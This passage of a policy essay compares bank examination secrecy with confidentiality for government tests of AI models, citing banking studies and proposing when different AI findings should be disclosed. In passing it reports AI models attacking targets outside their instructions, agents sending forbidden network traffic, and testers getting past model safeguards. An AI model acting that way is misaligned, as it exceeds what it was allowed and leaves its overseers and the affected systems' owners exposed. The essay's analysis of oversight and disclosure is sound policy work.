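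Congress could not get this result by copying the bank statute, which stops agencies from relying on Exemptions 5 and 8, and on Exemption 4 except for trade secrets. It leaves in place Exemption 1 (classified records) and Exemption 3 (other secrecy laws), both of which the government has cited to withhold the White House testing framework. An AI statute would have to bar agencies from using Exemption 3 to withhold the report, and require officials to write an unclassified version of anything they classify. Otherwise the agency under review could classify findings that embarrass it, or be suspected of doing so.

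A developer might avoid government tests so that there is no file for a reviewer to examine. The rule can reduce that temptation by covering every developer, whether or not it took part in testing. A report that a company declined to submit its model would be at least as damaging as most findings. Some developers might still prefer that to the publication of a warning they had ignored. In a voluntary system they could make that choice, and the reviewer would then have only the company's records to work from.

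## Where AI developers differ from banks

Congress protected bank examination reports mainly because publishing one could start a bank run. An AI developer has no depositors, so secrecy for government tests of AI models needs another justification. How much this weakens the comparison depends on how runs work and whether publishing bad news about banks has caused them.

### A bank run in numbers

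Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 15 in cash and has made loans worth 90, so it is solvent, with assets of 105. But the loans are worth 90 only if the bank can wait for borrowers to repay. A buyer with one day to decide will not pay full price for loans he cannot inspect, and in a forced sale they fetch 60. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank can pay only 15 + 60 = 75. It pays depositors in full, in the order they arrive, until the money runs out, and those at the back of the queue get nothing.

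The bank fails long before it has paid out 75. Once the cash is gone, it has to sell loans worth 1.50 for every 1 it pays out. If depositors withdraw an amount *w* greater than 15, the bank stays solvent only while its remaining loans cover its remaining deposits:

90 − 1.5 × (*w* − 15) ≥ 100 − *w*.

This works out to *w* ≤ 25. If depositors withdraw more than a quarter of the money, the bank can no longer repay everyone who stayed, so they should withdraw too.

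If examiners give this bank a poor rating because they distrust its managers, and the rating becomes public, the bank's loans are still as good as they were the day before. But even a depositor who thinks the examiners are wrong should try to withdraw his money first if he expects a quarter of the deposits to be withdrawn. The published rating can therefore ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

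Deposit insurance removes most of this danger for insured depositors. In the example, the bank survives if 75 of the 100 are insured and the insured depositors stay. An FDIC staff study of the three large bank failures of 2023, released in May 2026, suggests that insured depositors usually stay. According to Reg Report's *Uninsured depositors* (2026), fully insured retail depositors generally did not run, while the largest depositors withdrew all or nearly all their money. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of deposits at Signature Bank and First Republic were uninsured, and the share at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was higher. SVB and Signature lost half their deposits in three business days, and First Republic lost almost as much.

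Bad news can weaken a bank, because a bank's soundness depends partly on what people believe about it. Publishing a test result does not change an AI model's abilities. If testers find that a model writes working attack code in 14 of 20 attempts and a newspaper prints the figure, the model will be as good at writing attack code as it was before. More criminals may try to use it, however, which is a real harm.

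### What happened when regulators published their orders

The fear that disclosure causes bank runs can be tested, because American regulators have published their formal enforcement orders against banks since 1989. Regulators can issue these orders, which require a bank to fix its problems, when milder methods fail. The FDIC proposed publishing them in 1985, but banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea. Congress required publication four years later, during the savings and loan crisis, in a law known as FIRREA.

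Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, compared banks that received orders before and after the change. Their FOIA requests to the FDIC and the National Archives for the secret orders failed, so they identified them from the notices that FIRREA also made regulators publish when they ended an order. A notice from 1991, for example, might show that a bank had been under an order since 1987. This method misses secret orders that ended before the law took effect, so the researchers went back only four years. They matched banks under orders with banks of similar size in the same county, for a sample of 1,105 banks with orders and 920 without, covering 1985 to 1997.

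In the three years after an order, total deposits at banks whose orders were public fell by 3.2 to 7 percent relative to banks whose orders had been secret, depending on how the researchers matched the banks. The bank in the example could pay out 7 from its cash without selling any loans.

Under the new law, uninsured deposits fell by 24.9 percent at banks with orders, compared with similar banks without them. Publicity cannot explain all of this, since banks under orders were already in trouble, and insured deposits also fell by 15 percent although their owners had little to fear. But local newspapers covered only about one order in ten, and deposits fell much more at the banks they wrote about, though they may have picked the worst cases.

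The money mostly stayed in the banking system. Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that it went mainly to banks in the same and surrounding counties and came back in the years after the order ended. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2017) tracked the daily balance of every account at one distressed bank. Uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news, but new insured deposits largely replaced the money they withdrew.

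According to a summary of the 2020 version of the research from Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy teaches, banks with published orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks with secret ones. They also failed nearly nine months sooner, even though their capital had improved. Earlier failure might be good if the banks were doomed and would have lost more money by staying open, but it is a serious harm if some of them would have recovered.

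Publishing enforcement orders drove large depositors away from weak banks and may have hastened some failures, but it does not seem to have caused a general panic. *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* (Willardson and Brunmeier, 2006) reports 57 bank failures between January 1994 and August 2006, compared with more than 1,536 between 1980 and 1993. The economy was stronger in the later period, so the law deserves little credit for the decline, but so few failures are hard to reconcile with the banks' predictions. A published supervisory rating could still be more dangerous than a published order, because an order states what the bank must do to recover, while a rating of 4 alone shows depositors only that the bank is in trouble.

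### How publication changed the supervisors

FIRREA also exposed the regulators to public view, and they changed their behavior. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) reported that regulators issued more orders, stepped in sooner and relied more on signals the public could also see, such as a bank's reported losses. In the paper's 2019 draft, a bank was five times as likely to receive an order after the law as before it, given the same financial condition.

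This is difficult to interpret because Congress passed the law in the middle of a banking crisis and increased the available fines at the same time, so regulators had other reasons to be stricter. The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from local newspapers. After the law, regulators were 40 percent more likely to issue orders in places with higher newspaper circulation, and they acted 31 percent faster there. A national crisis or larger fines would not obviously produce that pattern.

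The orders also grew 46 percent longer, contained more boilerplate, and required another 5.5 years of education to understand. Some critics of FIRREA had predicted that examiners would be less forthcoming if their conclusions could appear in the newspaper, and the added boilerplate is consistent with that prediction. The research does not measure whether bankers told examiners less, so it does not test the main argument about candor.

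AI testers would probably respond to publicity in similar ways. They might report problems sooner and be harder on developers, as supporters of publication want. They might also spend more time on tests that journalists understand and less on obscure ones that matter more, and they might fill their reports with sentences nobody could object to.

### Named results from bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve has also published results for individual banks without waiting for them to get into trouble. In 2009, during the financial crisis, it estimated how the 19 largest American bank holding companies would fare in a recession worse than economists expected. On May 7 it named ten that needed more capital. If publishing bad news about banks causes runs, doing so during the crisis was very dangerous.

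*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) found that the share prices of the ten banks with capital gaps gained relative to those of the other nine, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that investors had already worked out which banks were weak and had feared larger gaps. Investors did learn the size of the gaps from the test, since banks with larger gaps than expected did worse. Morgan argued that the panic had been about missing information and that the test may have helped end it.

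This is some of the best evidence against the fear of publication, but the government had a rescue plan in place when it published the bad news. The Treasury had promised capital to any qualifying bank that could not raise it from investors, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had said that the government would not use the results to nationalize banks. The ten banks and several others went on to raise $100 billion in common equity. Such a plan might calm people who would panic at the results alone. Share prices also don't measure deposits directly, though investors would presumably value a bank less if they expected a run on it.

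*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) examined nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Federal Reserve published stress test results. Share prices and trading volumes moved more than usual, especially at riskier banks, so investors were learning something. The paper found little sign of harm, but noted that most of these years were calm and that few banks had failed the test. Heitz and Wheeler, however, found that after disclosure about 5 percent fewer analysts followed the tested banks, and the banks' share prices carried less bank-specific information. If official results discourage outsiders from doing their own research, an AI testing body that published everything could weaken the independent evaluators who might catch its mistakes.

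The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation has recommended naming banks only in a crisis, when confidence in particular institutions matters most, and publishing combined results the rest of the time. The traditional argument is nearly the reverse, holding that secrecy matters most in a crisis. The Federal Reserve still names banks in calm years. In June 2026 it published results for each of the 32 banks it tested and concluded that together they could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and go on lending (Federal Reserve, 2026). Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that the Federal Reserve also planned to disclose the confidential models behind the test. Also in June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to build a classified benchmark for AI.

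### What could play the part of a run in AI

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a bank run is an attack that uses a disclosed weakness before the developer has repaired it. Publishing a warning about the weakness would then cause the harm, as it does in a run. But the victims would be hospitals, companies and other outsiders, and the developer might lose little. The danger also ends once the developer repairs the weakness, whereas a bank is vulnerable to runs for as long as it takes deposits and makes loans.

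This danger justifies keeping the method secret until the developer repairs the flaw. That might take days for a flaw in a product like ChatGPT Agent, or much longer for a technique that works on models from several developers. Some weaknesses may never be fully repaired. For these, officials should set a date to review the secrecy and should have to justify extending it, or it will become permanent.

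Rivals can also learn from a finding. If testers report that an unreleased model has designed a working attack on an industrial control system, other developers and hostile governments learn that such a model is possible, which could speed up a race to build similar ones. This is a decent reason to keep the finding quiet before release, but a weaker one afterwards, when rivals can try the model themselves. Details of how the developer trained the model are ordinary trade secrets, which can stay confidential for as long as they are valuable, but a test result does not normally reveal them.

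Customers could also move to a competitor, investors could demand better terms, and a listed developer's share price could fall. Unlike a depositor in a bank run, who takes cash out of the bank, a shareholder who sells is paid by another investor, so the company keeps its cash. The developer finds it harder to raise money next time, but it has time to respond. Customers who switch resemble the depositors who moved to neighboring banks, and the industry keeps most of their business.

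Financial loss is a poor reason to keep an accurate finding secret, because investors have a legitimate interest in knowing it. A mistaken report, however, could cost a developer a great deal before anyone corrected it, and a small developer might not recover. Developers should therefore get a short period, perhaps two weeks, to check the facts before publication.

The argument for secrecy is stronger if a developer's financial failure could make its AI more dangerous. A developer that ran out of money might cut its safety staff first, or sell its models to a careless buyer. If that risk became serious, officials would need a plan for a failing developer, as they have for a failing bank, and keeping test results secret would not provide one.

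### Four types of finding

These reasons apply more strongly to some AI findings than to others, so a single rule would keep too much or too little secret. The table lists suggested dates for ending secrecy for each type of finding. The dates are judgments, and a developer or testing body could reasonably argue for others.

| Finding | Harm from disclosure | Harm from silence | When secrecy should lapse |
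|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into networks | Criminals learn which model to use; rivals learn what is possible | Defenders do not prepare; the public has only the developer's word | The main result at release, or after six months if the developer uses the model only internally. Test tasks and dangerous outputs only when they would no longer help anyone do harm |
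| Safeguard weakness, such as a way past the model's refusals | Attackers use the method before the repair | Customers trust a filter that fails; the developer has less reason to hurry | A general warning at release; the method after the repair, with a fixed date for review if there is none |
| Undesirable model behavior, such as attacking targets outside its task | Little help to attackers; embarrassment and lost sales | Customers give the model access to systems it may misuse | At release, or at once if customers already use the model |
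| Poor company procedure, such as ignoring a warning from staff | Thieves may exploit a security gap; staff may speak less freely | The company repeats the mistake with its next model | Security gaps after the repair; other findings after 90 days to respond. Names of junior staff stay secret |

The case for secrecy is weakest for findings about undesirable behavior. UK AISI's report that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions would not help a criminal much, because it describes what the model did without being asked. The report could help a company decide whether to let the model work unsupervised on its network.

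Findings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest to set a release date for, partly because the capabilities vary so much. If a test shows that a model can find flaws in common software, defenders know to update their systems. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a virus more contagious, the public can do almost nothing with the information, and even a short report could attract people who want to do harm. Officials might publish that the model had crossed a stated level of biological risk and give the rest to health authorities and the overseers in Congress. The public would then know that a serious question existed about the model, which is more than it learns now.

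A finding can also belong in two rows, because testers who get past a safeguard often discover what the model can do without it. The cautious approach is to split the report and date each part separately, although this would let officials call everything a safeguard weakness.

### Who could protect themselves if they knew

In a bank run, a depositor who is warned early gains at the expense of the others. The bank in the example can pay only 75, so anyone who is paid in full leaves less for the rest. Warning everyone makes depositors as a group worse off, because the rush to withdraw reduces assets worth 105 to 75.

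A warning about an AI model usually helps without this side effect. A hospital that updates its software because of a test report does not weaken other hospitals. Attackers may turn to less careful targets, but total harm should still fall if many organizations act.

Officials could weigh a warning against the risk of helping attackers, as in this invented example. Suppose four criminal groups have already found a way past a model's safeguards, each will attack one hospital, and warned hospitals stop 60 percent of attacks.

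| What officials publish | Groups that attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| A warning without the method | 6 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 |
| The warning and the method | 24 | 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 |

Giving the warning without the method is best here, even though it prompts two more groups to look for the weakness. If warned hospitals could stop only 20 percent of attacks, the warning would lead to 4.8 successful attacks and silence would be better. Officials would have to guess these numbers, but they can at least see from the calculation that they need to ask how many people have probably found the weakness already and whether the people at risk can do anything about it.

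Banks are among the customers who could use the findings. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* advises them to ask a vendor whether a model has been through the federal assessment, whether the tested version is the one on sale, which findings the vendor can share, and whether a significant upgrade would trigger another review. A bank that cannot show outsiders its own examination report would be asking an AI developer for something similar, with good reason, because its customers' money may depend on the answer.

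### Testing a product or an institution

Bank supervisors mostly examine an institution. Tarullo explains that regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so their rules rely on substitutes such as its capital. Supervisors supplement these rules with judgment, and at the largest banks dedicated teams do this continuously. Their opinions depend on years of conversation and on documents that outsiders never see, so someone who read only one critical letter might well misjudge it.

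AI testers mostly examine a product. They give a model a task, count how often it succeeds, and can repeat the test. After release, a university laboratory can run a similar test, so officials gain little by keeping their results secret. But the laboratory normally can't repeat tests that used a version without safeguards. The government may be the only independent source of those results, so withholding them does more harm.

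The distinction between testing a model and examining a bank is not a sharp one, because a model's safety also depends on the company. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' forbidden network traffic in May 2026 and did not understand it until July. A test of the model in isolation could not have revealed the engineers' failure to understand it. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit permanently would see such failures, and their work would be much closer to a bank examiner's. They would also hear half-formed worries and unflattering stories about colleagues, which would strengthen the case for keeping those conversations private.

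### Models that nobody can recall

Regulators can close a failing bank, and the insurance fund pays its insured depositors. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. But if a developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone who downloaded them, including criminals, can keep using the model indefinitely, even if the developer publishes a safer version.

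Nobody can repair a model once its weights are public, so testing before release matters more and secrecy afterwards is less useful. A rule that keeps a weakness secret until it is repaired makes no sense for such a model. Officials should publish the main findings when the weights come out, or preferably shortly before, while the developer can still call off the release. A company hosting the model could then add its own filters. Officials should still take some care with instructions for getting past the safeguards, though people with the weights can often work out how to do this themselves.

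The White House testing framework reportedly leaves out open models. Campus Technology commented that this exclusion will be hard to defend if open models approach the cyber abilities of closed ones.

### Good news only

A bank is not allowed to advertise a good examination rating, but AI developers can apparently mention a successful test and keep quiet about an embarrassing one. If so, American practice since June 2026 is more favorable to developers than examination secrecy is to banks.

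The agreements between CAISI and the developers should settle whether a developer may quote CAISI's findings, and whether one that quotes the good findings must also disclose the bad ones. But the full texts do not appear to be public, and NIST's announcement left these terms out. The White House framework might answer these questions for its own reviews, but the government has withheld it too.

AI developers have been able to publish at least some test results, and not only favorable ones. The OpenAI and Anthropic posts to which NIST referred readers in September 2025 mentioned flaws, as do some system cards. But companies are much less likely to publish an unrepaired flaw, or a disagreement with the testers about how serious a flaw was, than a flaw they have already repaired, which is fairly good news.

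Suppose ten models come out in a year and the government tests six of them. Four do well and two do badly. The developers of the four announce their results, and the developers of the other six models don't mention testing. A customer who looks at one of those six cannot tell whether it did badly or was never tested. The chance that it did badly is only one in three, so a developer can conceal a bad result by not mentioning the test.

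If six developers each had a model tested and four published their results, a government list of the tested models would show customers which two had stayed silent. The list would not need to include any results. A developer with a mediocre result might then publish it to avoid looking like one of the worst. This would not work for a test whose existence was secret. It would also be unfair to a developer whose contract barred it from publishing, so the list would need to come with permission to publish.

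Officials could go further and discourage selective quotation. If a developer mentioned a government test in its marketing or system card, the agency would automatically be free to publish a summary of all its findings on that model, except for methods that still worked. A stricter alternative is the bank rule, which bars the company and its staff from mentioning the result without permission. That would stop misleading advertising, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from describing how it repaired ChatGPT Agent.

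### The best reply for the bank model

Defenders of the bank model can accept nearly all of this and still say that the comparison holds. Runs explain only part of bank secrecy. The second purpose that the court found in *Consumers Union v. Heimann*, cooperation between banks and examiners, does not depend on the risk of runs. Frank talk matters in AI testing too. Testers need to know which defenses the engineers distrust, which experiments they abandoned and what they would attack first. Benchmark scores do not provide this information, and an American developer that regrets its openness can stop taking part.

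This is a good reply, and it supports secrecy for much of what testers and developers tell each other, for example in the weekly meetings UK AISI held with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5. An engineer who expected his remarks to appear in a public report would have good reason not to speculate in such a meeting.

The reply is a much weaker argument for keeping the final result of a test confidential. Since 1989, at least in the most serious cases, American bank regulators have published the final order and kept the examination findings behind it confidential, as Willardson and Brunmeier noted. The boilerplate in those orders is a reason to write the public document separately from the private one, so that officials who become cautious in public can remain blunt with the company. Publishing the dates in the table of findings would not require UK AISI or OpenAI to publish what their staff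 said to each other in those weekly meetings.
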